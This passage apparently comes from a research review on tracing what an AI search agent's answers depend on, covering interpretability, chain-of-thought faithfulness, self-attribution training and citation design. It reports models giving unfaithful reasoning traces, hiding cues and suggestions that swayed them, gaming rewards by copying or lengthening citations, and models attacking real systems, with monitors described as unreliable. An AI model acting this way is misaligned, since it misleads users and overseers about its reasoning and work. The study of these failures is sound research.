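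To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, a researcher chooses a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The network passes if changing an activation always has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. But if the map can be any function, nearly every network that gives the right answers will pass.

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute a + b first or b + c first. If a layer's activations are different for every input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover all three numbers from them and do the addition itself. To "set a + b to 7", the researcher replaces the activations with those for another input in which a + b is 7 and c is unchanged. The network then outputs 7 + c, as it would if it computed a + b first. The same method works for b + c, so the test supports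 both algorithms whichever one the network uses.

Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple maps, especially linear ones, which can't do much computation themselves. Some evidence supports this choice. A single list of numbers in the embedding matrix controlled how MiniLM treated rare words, and one vector was enough to shift Gemma2-2B from copying to recall. A linear map that passes many interventions is therefore evidence of something real in the model. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and researchers who rely on it may miss anything stored in a more complicated way.

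### The number of parts

The computation these methods need also grows quickly. Testing each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 runs for one token, or 307,200 for a 300-token answer. Testing every pair of heads takes 523,776 runs for one token. These figures exclude the runs needed to test the MLPs and to find which prompt positions matter. Lu and colleagues ran short of time even with a small ranker, and traced the inputs of only 3 of its 13 matching heads.

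Researchers can use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component individually from a few runs, much as influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example. They can then run exact tests on the components with the largest estimates. This makes it feasible to search large models for important components, but estimating effects one component at a time can still miss components that matter only in combination.

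Automation doesn't shorten the explanation, either. A complete account of one answer from a search agent would have to cover every query it wrote, every page it read and every token of its reasoning. At about 13 copying heads per token, a 300-token answer would involve about 3,900 copying events, in addition to whatever the rest of the model did. Someone would have to summarise them, and a short summary would leave out most of the causes.

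### A change of priorities at the laboratories

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team announced in December 2026 that it had moved away from its main aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It had pursued this by splitting networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has turned to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

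Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers try to solve specific problems directly and measure progress by experiment.

Neither change proves that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but much of the case for the new priorities is about urgency. Anthropic's models have behaved in unwanted ways, including attacking real computer systems, and the team has to investigate why. To do that, it often needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its context influenced it. An engineer trying to explain a search answer needs much the same information.

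The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors built on these tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. One reason for developing them is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, so the reasoning it does write may leave out more of what led to an answer.

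## Asking the model what it relied on

An engineer can also ask the model itself why it gave an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and a search agent's trace often discusses the pages it has read. But a model generates these explanations and traces the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the architecture forces them to match the computation behind the answer. They may be accurate, but they need to be checked against an experiment.

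The basic test is to add a cue to the question, or remove one, and compare the answers. Suppose a model dates the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1932, but switches to 1934 when the user adds "I think it was 1934". The remark changed the answer, so if the model then says it remembered the date from histories of Sydney, its explanation is unfaithful. The opposite error is to credit the user's remark for an answer the model would have given anyway. Many tests count only omitted cues, so a model could pass them by mentioning every cue it sees.

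### Planted hints

Early results were discouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which models saw multiple-choice examples where the first option was always correct, and then favoured the first option on new questions. When researchers later put hints about the answer in the prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

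Newer reasoning models vary widely in how openly they acknowledge the hints they use. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open models with six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Rates were lowest for hints that work through social pressure, at 35.5% for appeals to consistency and 53.9% for appeals to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but far fewer in the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer misses most of them.

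### Cues that arrive through a tool

A cue can appear in a trace without any statement that it affected the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, therefore looked for an explicit decision to tailor the answer. They asked about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt revealed which side the user preferred, either in a summary or through raw material such as emails. Identical text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

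The main measure is the share of answers that follow the preference without any such statement in the trace:

share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision).

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of their traces state the decision, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without stating the decision in the trace. This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for all 15 open models when the cue came through a tool. A search agent receives its pages through a tool, so its trace may be least informative about the influences that matter most in search.

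However, the cue may not have influenced the answer in some of these silent cases. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But each scenario appeared once with a preference for one side and once with a preference for the other, so a model that ignored the preference and always chose the same side would match it half the time and have nothing to disclose. If models pay less attention to cues from tools, such coincidental matches would be more common with those cues and could explain part of the gap. The cues were also about what the user would like to hear, and models may report factual evidence more openly.

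Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

### Whether the answer follows from the reasoning

A reasoning trace could mention every cue and still have little influence on the answer. To test this, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), early work by Lanham and colleagues found that models varied widely in how much they relied on their own reasoning, and that larger and more capable models seemed less faithful. The paper also describes later work in which the reasoning influenced the answer more on problems that needed more computation and in models trained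 specifically to reason.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They used only arguments that contradicted the model's original conclusion. To pass, the model had to meet two conditions:

- In both the original and the altered run, the reasoning and the answer had to agree, unless the model explained why it had changed its mind.
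- The inserted argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because they were inconsistent. For example, a model's reasoning might support one option before the model picks another. Failures were most common in mathematics and code. Accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness, and reinforcement learning sometimes made models less faithful without making them less accurate.

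The second condition is debatable because a model fails if its output points out the planted flaw and returns to the original answer, even though this looks like good reasoning. Since most failures came from inconsistency, this problem probably doesn't explain the main result.

### The traces of search agents

A search agent's trace has more parts to check, because the agent alternates between reasoning, searching and reading. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, defined a measure for each of three links:

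- Think-search faithfulness: the query follows from a gap in knowledge that the preceding reasoning identified.
- Information-think faithfulness: the reasoning after a search makes proper use of what the search returned.
- Think-answer faithfulness: the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two links, and the third was scored mostly by checking whether the answer's words appeared in the reasoning. On Natural Questions, Search-R1, whose training rewarded only correct answers, scored 0.935 on the first link and 0.685 on the second. On HotpotQA, it scored 0.564 on the second link.

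On Natural Questions, a variant of Search-R1 with an added reward for formatting scored only 0.241 on the second link and 0.032 on the third. Its traces often went straight from the search results to the next query without discussing the results. Yet it answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.0% for the original. The traces can't show whether the documents influenced its answers without appearing in its reasoning or whether it answered from memory.

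Zhou and colleagues then trained an agent with their own method, VERITAS, which adds small rewards for faithfulness to the reward for a correct answer. In the version that rewarded only the second link, the average score for that link rose from 0.608 to 0.697 across seven datasets, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The researchers phased in the new reward after the first round of training. When they applied it from the start, the faithfulness score reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 43.3%, which they attribute to the agent learning to game the reward.

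The gain in faithfulness is hard to interpret because the same small judge model supplied the training reward and scored the results. The judge's ratings matched those of one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples, but the agent may partly have learned to produce whatever this judge scores highly.

A more basic limitation is that all three measures only compare pieces of text. Suppose an agent recalls 1932 from memory, finds a page that gives the year, writes "the page says 1932" and answers "1932". Each link would pass, even though the agent might have given the same answer without the page. VERITAS therefore rewards a coherent account of the search, but an engineer would still have to remove the page to find out whether that account is true.

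### Naming the most influential document

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compares a model's account of what it relied on with the effect of removing documents. It introduces GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 documents from the web. Each question has an average of 9.2 documents, with at least one on each side.

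Repetition can influence a model's answer. Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that all contradicted their initial answer. Depending on the model, paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, while different documents changed it in 63% to 68%. For Llama-3.1-70B, different documents changed the answer more often when there were only one or two, and paraphrases did so when there were more. When Llama was given one document on each side, it was also 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document that agreed with it came first. An accurate explanation of such an answer would have to mention repetition and order, although neither affects the quality of the evidence.

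For 200 of the questions, Naphade asked Llama which document's removal would matter most. The correct answer was the document whose individual removal changed the probability of "yes" the most. Llama named it for 26% of the questions. Random guessing would have been right for about 11%, since each question had an average of 9.2 documents, so Llama did better than chance but was still usually wrong.

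This measure has a weakness too, because leave-one-out understates the influence of documents that repeat each other. Tiny differences may then decide which document counts as the most influential, so Llama could name a page that was central to its answer and still be marked wrong. A fairer score would compare the named document's influence with the top document's, so that naming a near-tied document would lower the score only slightly.

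Naphade's figures for the documents' total effect don't show how common such near-ties were. The paper reports that reading all the documents moved Llama's probability of "yes" by only 0.0074 on average, yet changed its answer on 12.1% of the questions. That average is close to the difference between the mean probabilities with documents (0.688) and without them (0.681), so increases on some questions probably cancelled out decreases on others.

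Other researchers ask the model what it would have answered without a particular input, a prediction that is easy to check. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and found that the models mostly underestimated how often their answers would change. The wording of the question made a large difference. On one dataset, the median share of answers that the models expected to change rose from 10.3% to 32.0% when the researchers stopped telling them that repeating the current answer was normal. But across four alternative wordings, actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 comparisons.

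Larger models seem better at the related task of editing an input so that their own answer will change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the success rate was about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling of model size.

### Training a model to report its dependence

*Did the Model Use That?*, from October 2026, tests whether models credit a piece of information when, and only when, their answer depends on it. Each piece points to a known answer, X. The researchers record the model's answer with the piece present, then ask the question four more times without it. The piece is

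- influential if the model answers X with the piece present and at most one of the four other answers is X,
- not influential if the model doesn't answer X with the piece present, or if at least three of the four other answers are X,
- unscored in the remaining cases, which made up 1% to 6% of those involving user suggestions.

Every prompt includes an instruction to end with a line that begins "RELIED ON", followed by either the information the answer depended on or "none". The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential pieces that the model lists and the share of non-influential pieces that it leaves out. A model that always writes "none" or always lists everything scores 0.50.

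Eleven frontier models answered 1,708 questions that included suggestions such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They scored between 0.50 and 0.66. When a suggestion changed their answer, nine of the models credited it only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

The researchers then trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with a method called CREDIT. They took each model's own responses and replaced only the last line with the one that the repeated runs showed to be correct. Training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. On a test of 105 trivia questions with user suggestions, the models' scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On the larger set that the frontier models had answered, the trained models scored 0.79–0.81.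 The table gives some of the results for that set.

| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

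The frontier models were given only the instruction, so the comparison doesn't show that they couldn't learn the task. The researchers also trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning instead of its last line. Its reasoning then scored 0.74, but its last line still scored 0.50. Leaving the last line out of the training made no difference. A model can apparently learn to report an influence in its reasoning without telling the user about it.

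A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it also scores well on this test. Its balanced accuracy is 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it has influenced them. The rule does no better than chance on the harder cases, where the answer agrees with the suggestion. The three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on those cases, so they had learned to do more than notice agreement.

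The trained models still made many mistakes. When a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the series *Dallas*, the trained Qwen3-8B agreed and wrote "RELIED ON: none", even though it had answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without the suggestion. In 48 of the 50 false credits that annotators examined, the model credited information it hadn't needed.

The skill transferred only partly to new kinds of information. For Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer appeared in a tag attached to the question, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be a professor. It hardly changed for notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), rising from 0.62 to 0.63. On passages from another benchmark that contained arguments for false answers, it rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training on user suggestions alone lowered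 the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. With two conflicting pieces of information in the prompt, the three main models reached only 0.75 to 0.79.

### Self-prediction and introspection

CREDIT teaches a model to predict how its answer would change if someone removed a piece of information. The paper claims accurate self-attribution, but not that the model introspects by inspecting its own internal state. A model can make such predictions without introspection. For example, it could infer that a suggestion probably mattered because the question was obscure and the suggestion was stated confidently.

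They measured how well such signs predict influence by training a classifier on only the question and the suggested answer, using cases where the model's answer agreed with the suggestion. Given one influential and one non-influential case, it ranked the influential one higher 78% of the time. Adding the model's "RELIED ON" line raised this to 87%, so the line contained extra information, but much of the dependence was predictable from the question and suggested answer alone. The reasoning also often contained a draft of the line. After training, the final version contradicted the draft 26% of the time, compared with 2% before, so the trained line is evidently not just a summary of the reasoning above it.

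Some evidence suggests that models have information about themselves that others can't easily learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained to predict the first from the same behavioural data. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the two models may differ in their training or in how they learn, which would give the first an advantage without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but does not treat this as evidence of explicit awareness of how they process information.

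*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The model must also represent something about those states, such as "I guessed this answer", rather than just use them, as it does for every task.

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment on whether a model follows memory or context when the two conflict. For example, a model trained on text that gives Paris as the capital of France might be given a passage that gives Rome instead. Earlier researchers had used the model's activations to measure how strong each belief was and sorted the results into three groups. The model then had to predict the group after being shown some examples. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time for one belief and 54% for the other.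 Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the model's input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% and 55% of the time. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it used information about its own internal state to determine whether it was following memory or the text.

In another experiment, Claude models sometimes detected when researchers had added the vector for a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models, which often reported tampering even when only the prompt pushed them towards the concept. The models may therefore have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was. An engineer has no good reason yet to treat a model's account of its sources as a direct observation, although these results don't prove that models can't introspect.

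### When a prediction is good enough

A model's explanations can be useful even if it doesn't introspect. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure of success was

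(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% would remove 30% of them. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

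A user who wants to know how much an answer adds to what they already believed may need only a good prediction of whether the answer depended on their suggestion. On the 1,708 questions, about 47% of the trained Qwen3-8B's answers that agreed with the user's suggestion depended on it. Based on the reported error rates, this share is about 75% when the model credits the suggestion in its last line and about 26% when it writes "none" there. The last line therefore helps a user judge whether the model has independently confirmed a belief, although "none" is not proof that it has.

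The same prediction is much less useful for investigating a particular mistake. A model that has learned which suggestions usually matter will do worst on unusual cases, which are often the ones that prompt an investigation. Even a correct prediction leaves out how the influence worked, which an engineer needs to know to correct the answer. For example, the model may have copied a year from a page, or the page may only have helped it recall the year.

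The predictions also share the flaws of the removal test that produced the training labels. If two pages both state a fact the model can't produce without a source, neither page is influential by the definition above. A model that had learned the definition perfectly would therefore write "RELIED ON: none" for an answer it could not have given without at least one of them.

When an engineer can rerun the system, doing so makes more sense than asking the model. The researchers estimate that a single extra answer generated without the suggestion matches their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this is somewhat optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to create the labels. Rerunning requires at least one new answer for each piece of information tested, and more to test combinations. It may also be impractical for a tool result in the middle of an agent's search,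 and a user who sees only one response can't do it. In those cases, a trained model's statement may be the only evidence of influence, and its measured error rate indicates how far to trust it.

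## Building systems whose answers are easier to trace

Rerunning a system to find out what a document contributed takes a lot of computation, partly because the document could have affected anything in the answer. A designer can narrow the possibilities in advance, for example by letting the model see only a few quotations when it writes. Several designs make part of the path from source to answer easier to check, but each has drawbacks.

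| Design | What it guarantees | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing quotations before writing | The quotations are in the sources, if software checks them | Less complete answers | The model picks quotations to fit an answer it already had |
| A word-based retriever | Anyone can recompute a document's rank | It misses documents that use other words | The writer ignores the documents |
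| Identifiers made of text | People can read them | Titles may be missing or alike | The model guesses the title from the question |
| Training on source identifiers | The cited document exists, if software allows only known titles | Much more training text | The model learned the fact somewhere else |
| Rewards based on removing cited text | Nothing about a single answer | Extra runs during training | The reward vanishes for facts the model knows |
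| An evidence graph | Each recorded finding has a web address | More searching | The model draws the links itself |
| Rules for the final decision | Anyone can recompute the decision from its inputs | Someone has to write the rules | The model extracts the wrong inputs |

### From quotations to an answer

Suppose someone asks how long the Sydney Harbour Bridge took to build. The retriever returns three useful pages. Page A gives 1923 as the year work began, page B gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened, and page C mentions that digging for the foundations started only in 1925. A quote-first pipeline continues in three steps:

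1. A model reads the pages and copies out the relevant sentences.
2. Software compares each quotation with its page and rejects any that don't match.
3. A model receives the question and the remaining quotations, but not the pages, and writes the answer.

The model's memory can influence the first step. If the model has memorized that the bridge took nine years, it may choose the sentences from A and B because they fit that figure. The software accepts both quotations because they are genuine.

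It can enter again at the third step, because no quotation gives a duration. The model may subtract 1923 from 1932 or write "nine years" from memory, and the reader sees the same words either way. The model may also add that the Depression delayed the work, which none of the quotations mention.

The model's omissions also matter. If it doesn't quote page C, neither the writing model nor the reader gets the information that only seven years had passed since digging began.

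The design makes the third step easy to test. An engineer can change 1923 to 1913 in the quotation and see whether the answer becomes 19 years. Three quotations have only eight subsets, so the engineer can also try every combination. The engineer still has to go back to the pages to find out why the model chose those quotations.

*Traceable Scholarship* (2026) calls the principle behind this design "evidence before fluency". It aims to prevent a model from writing a full explanation first and a researcher from then looking for "decorative sources" to support it. The prompts in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) tell a model never to paraphrase, and to return an empty list for any document that contains nothing relevant. A system that shows only verbatim extracts has no third step, but it can't answer "nine years" unless a page gives that figure.

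Instructing a model to quote exactly doesn't guarantee that it will, so some systems enforce exact quotation while the model writes. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) presents FullCite. In one version, once the model starts a quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the cited document. But FullCite puts the quotation after the claim, so even an exact quotation can be a post-rationalization.

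Exact quotations also often fail to support the whole claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions based on guidelines for heart disease and diabetes, and required a quotation after each claim. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In a typical failure, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation supported only the aspirin and included no starting date.

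Much of the missing evidence was in the guidelines. When another model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The researchers conclude that many claims were grounded in those sections. The sections support these claims, but the model could still have recalled the twelfth week from training.

*VeriCite* (2025) comes closest to measuring the drawbacks of quote-first writing. Its system combines statements from a first draft with statements drawn from selected evidence. Answers written from the selected evidence alone were substantially less correct, apparently because the draft had contributed facts that the selection missed.

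### Retrievers and identifiers that people can read

A designer can also pair a transparent retriever with an opaque language model that writes the answer. With BM25 as the retriever, an engineer can explain exactly why a page reached the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan used this setup in their planting tests, and copied words still led the model to cite the wrong passage in some cases. For 37% of their questions from Natural Questions, all five passages came from a single document, so the model had little choice about what to cite.

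However, BM25 misses useful pages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared it with a dense retriever and with a language model that chose sections by reading their summaries. The language model returned fewer sections and included the right one more often than either alternative, but it is also the hardest of the three to explain.

In generative retrieval, descriptive document identifiers can make errors easier to trace. If a system returns the page titled "Sydney Opera House" for a question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, an engineer can guess that it confused the two landmarks, and can check at which word of the title the right page scored below the wrong one. A numeric identifier such as 48213 would not help explain the error.

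In *eXplainable Bayesian Multi-Perspective Generative Retrieval*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2024) used models that generate Wikipedia titles, then applied explanation tools to a second model that reranked the pages. One of these tools, LIME, fits a simple model to the score changes caused by small edits to the text. For a question about who sings "Something Just Like This", LIME ranked "Chainsmokers", the duo's name, second, behind a separator marker with no meaning of its own. Using word scores from LIME and SHAP to rerank the pages raised the accuracy of the final answers by 1.73%, but the scores don't explain why the first model generated a particular title.

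Readable titles also let a model guess which document to cite. In preliminary experiments for *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models memorised titles better than numbers. They tested a model on invented documents to see how much it relied on resemblance between the title and the answer. It cited correctly 55.9% of the time when the right title was among the closest matches, and 40.0% when hundreds of other titles were typically closer. The second figure is good evidence that the model had learned more than title matching, though guessing clearly helped.

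### Teaching a model where its facts came from

Source-aware training aims to let a model cite documents it learned from without retrieving them. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, continued training an existing model on documents with identifiers inserted in the text. They then used some of the documents to train it to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the others.

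Their documents contained facts about invented people, and each fact appeared in exactly one document. The identifiers, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", combined parts of the people's surnames so that they would have some connection to the text, but not enough for the model to work out the identifier from the question.

Huang and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia, ordinary web pages and scientific papers as well as invented documents. When they only added each document's title to its text, 2.4% of the citations were right on questions about scientific papers. They then generated practice questions in two directions, from a title to the document's facts and from facts to the title, which raised the figure to 32.6%. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93 out of 100 for answer accuracy on these questions but cited none of the right papers.

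The practice questions added 2.75 billion tokens to a collection of 390 million. They let the model answer without reading any documents, whereas the researchers estimate that a comparable RAG system needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question.

The trained model was much better at recognising a document than at citing it. In a separate test on invented documents, it named the right title 95.2% of the time when given the full text, but only 54.2% of the time when given just a question and its own answer.

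Even a correct title doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document. The model was trained to link facts to titles as a separate task, and it may already have learned the fact in its original training. The invented documents come closest to ruling this out, because they can't have been in the original training data. For a familiar fact, an engineer would still have to remove the cited document and retrain the model to test whether the document was the source.

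### Rewarding citations that make a difference

Training can also teach a model to cite the text in its prompt that its answer depended on. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the removal test into a reward. For each statement, they calculate

reward = log p(statement | only the cited text) − log p(statement | everything except the cited text).

The first term is high if the cited text is enough for the model to produce the statement, and the second is low if that text is necessary.

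In the example of the two documents that both date the bridge to 1932, suppose the model gives that answer with probability 0.9 if it has either document and 0.2 if it has neither. Citing only document A gives a reward of log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0, because the model still has B when A is removed. Citing both gives log 0.9 − log 0.2, or about 1.5. The reward therefore solves the problem of duplicates if the model cites all of them. But if the model has memorized the year and answers with probability 0.9 whichever documents it has, every citation gets a reward of 0, which provides no training signal.

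The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model propose ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised its average citation F1 across five datasets from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the chosen citations instead raised it to 77.9, and combining the two methods raised it to 79.1. The correctness of the answers hardly changed. However, GPT-4o scored the citations by whether they supported the statements, so these gains don't measure how much more faithful the citations became.

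The model also found a shortcut. The winning citations tended to be slightly longer, so it learned to cite more text. On HotpotQA, citation precision was only 62.9%. The researchers then lengthened some of the losing citations with random sentences so that length no longer predicted the winner, and precision rose to 82.3%. (*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies related training to the reasoning a model writes about its own answers.)

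Other rewards depend only on whether the cited text supports the claim. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model judges whether the cited snippets support each claim fully, partly or not at all, and the claim scores 1, 0.5 or 0 accordingly. An agent can therefore score 1 by recalling a fact and then finding a snippet that fully supports it.

Rewarding a model for supported sentences can make its answers worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. A copied sentence is almost always supported, so the model learned to copy. The share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and they contained only 27.6% of the expected short answers, down from 45.5%. When they penalised copying instead, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

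The method gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add information beyond the question, and that the passages support. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gets no credit for a good one beside it. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate for the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of those sentences that were supported rose by 46%.

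This probably makes answers more useful, but it doesn't make them easier to trace. A copied sentence has an obvious origin, while one in the model's own words may combine several passages or come from what the model learned in training. The reward is the same in either case, as long as the passages support the sentence.

### Evidence graphs and rules

Long searches produce too much text for a reader to follow, so some systems organise the findings in a graph. In *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), Searcher agents browse the web and a Navigator agent turns their findings into a graph. Some nodes are pieces of evidence, each with its web address, and others are claims. Links show which evidence or earlier claims support or contradict a claim. The Navigator orders further searches for weak claims, then writes the answer using only the question and the graph.

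When answering the question about the river in Shakespeare's birthplace, an ordinary agent may take Stratford-upon-Avon from memory and never look for a source. In Argus, if the Navigator records the birthplace as a claim, it could appear as one without support, and the Navigator could send a Searcher to check it.

The structure improves accuracy as well as readability. With eight Searchers per question, Argus scored 74.5% on BrowseComp. Removing the labels from the graph lowered the score to 72.0%, and giving the Navigator the same findings as plain text lowered it to 69.3%. With 64 Searchers, the full system reached 86.2%, but the Searchers used 25.6 million tokens per question, compared with 0.4 million for a Searcher working alone.

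The researchers call the result "fully auditable", which is true of what the graph records. But the Navigator selects what to include and which evidence supports which claim, and it could answer from memory while citing a sound graph. Its final input was at most 21,500 tokens, so an engineer could test for this by deleting a piece of evidence and the claims that depend on it, rerunning only the last step and checking whether the answer changes.

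Argus's training does include a comparison of this kind, but for extra searches instead of individual pieces of evidence. A judge scores the answer that the Navigator gives before and after it checks its claims, and the reward is

after + 0.5 × (after − before), limited to between 0 and 1.

If the scores are 0.4 before checking and 0.6 after, the reward is 0.7. But if the judge gives only 0 or 1, the limit cancels the bonus, so a right answer earns 1 whether or not the checking helped.

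A symbolic decision layer would use a written rule, rather than the model, to make the final decision. For example, the model might extract a year from each page, and the rule would accept a year only if two independent publishers gave it and none disagreed. Anyone could then apply the rule by hand to the extracted years. The rule would still go wrong if the model misread a page or mistook two copies of the same article for independent sources. Rules are much easier to write for dates or eligibility than for open questions.

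*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a only partly traceable system for handling bank alerts about possible money laundering. A language model still decides whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert, but it must cite numbered evidence and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts its decision. The system then changes a key fact, for example by removing a suspicious business partner, and checks whether the decision and its reasons change accordingly. On synthetic data, the system scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations but 0.76 for responding coherently to such changes, so valid citations were evidently easier to achieve than reasons that followed the evidence.

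### Why an agent's log is not a causal record

A search agent's log is easy to read, but it shows only the run that happened. If the first search had returned something else, the agent might have written different later queries and read different pages. Suppose the agent needs to name the river in Shakespeare's birthplace, and the first search gives the wrong town. The second search may then find an accurate page about that town's river, so the second step looks correct on its own.

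Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, built a benchmark to test whether anyone can find the original fault. They took runs that had ended in a correct answer and changed the results of one search, for example by deleting them or adding outdated information. The agent kept its earlier steps and continued from there. Because they had chosen which search to change, they knew the right diagnosis.

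In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions that need three linked facts. It recovered from most of the faults, giving a wrong answer in 100 of 584 altered runs. The table shows how often each method identified the faulty search in those 100 runs.

| Method | Fault in search 1 (43 runs) | Fault in search 2 (36 runs) | Fault in search 3 (21 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the first search whose results lack the right answer | 91% | 0% | 0% |
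| Have a language model read the log | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair one search and keep the later ones | 51% | 25% | 48% |

All three methods had access to the right answer, which an engineer investigating a real failure may not have. Even so, they identified only 39, 29 and 41 of the 100 faults, fewer than the 43 someone would have found by always blaming the first search.

The researchers also tested subtler faults by changing a single fact in otherwise relevant pages. One question was about the president of a country that had set up a truth commission with Indonesia. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with an unrelated name in the results of the second search, and the agent replied that the president's name wasn't given. The language model that read the log incorrectly identified the third search, where the failure became visible, as the source. When the researchers instead repaired one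 search at a time and left the later ones unchanged, they correctly traced the failure to the second search.

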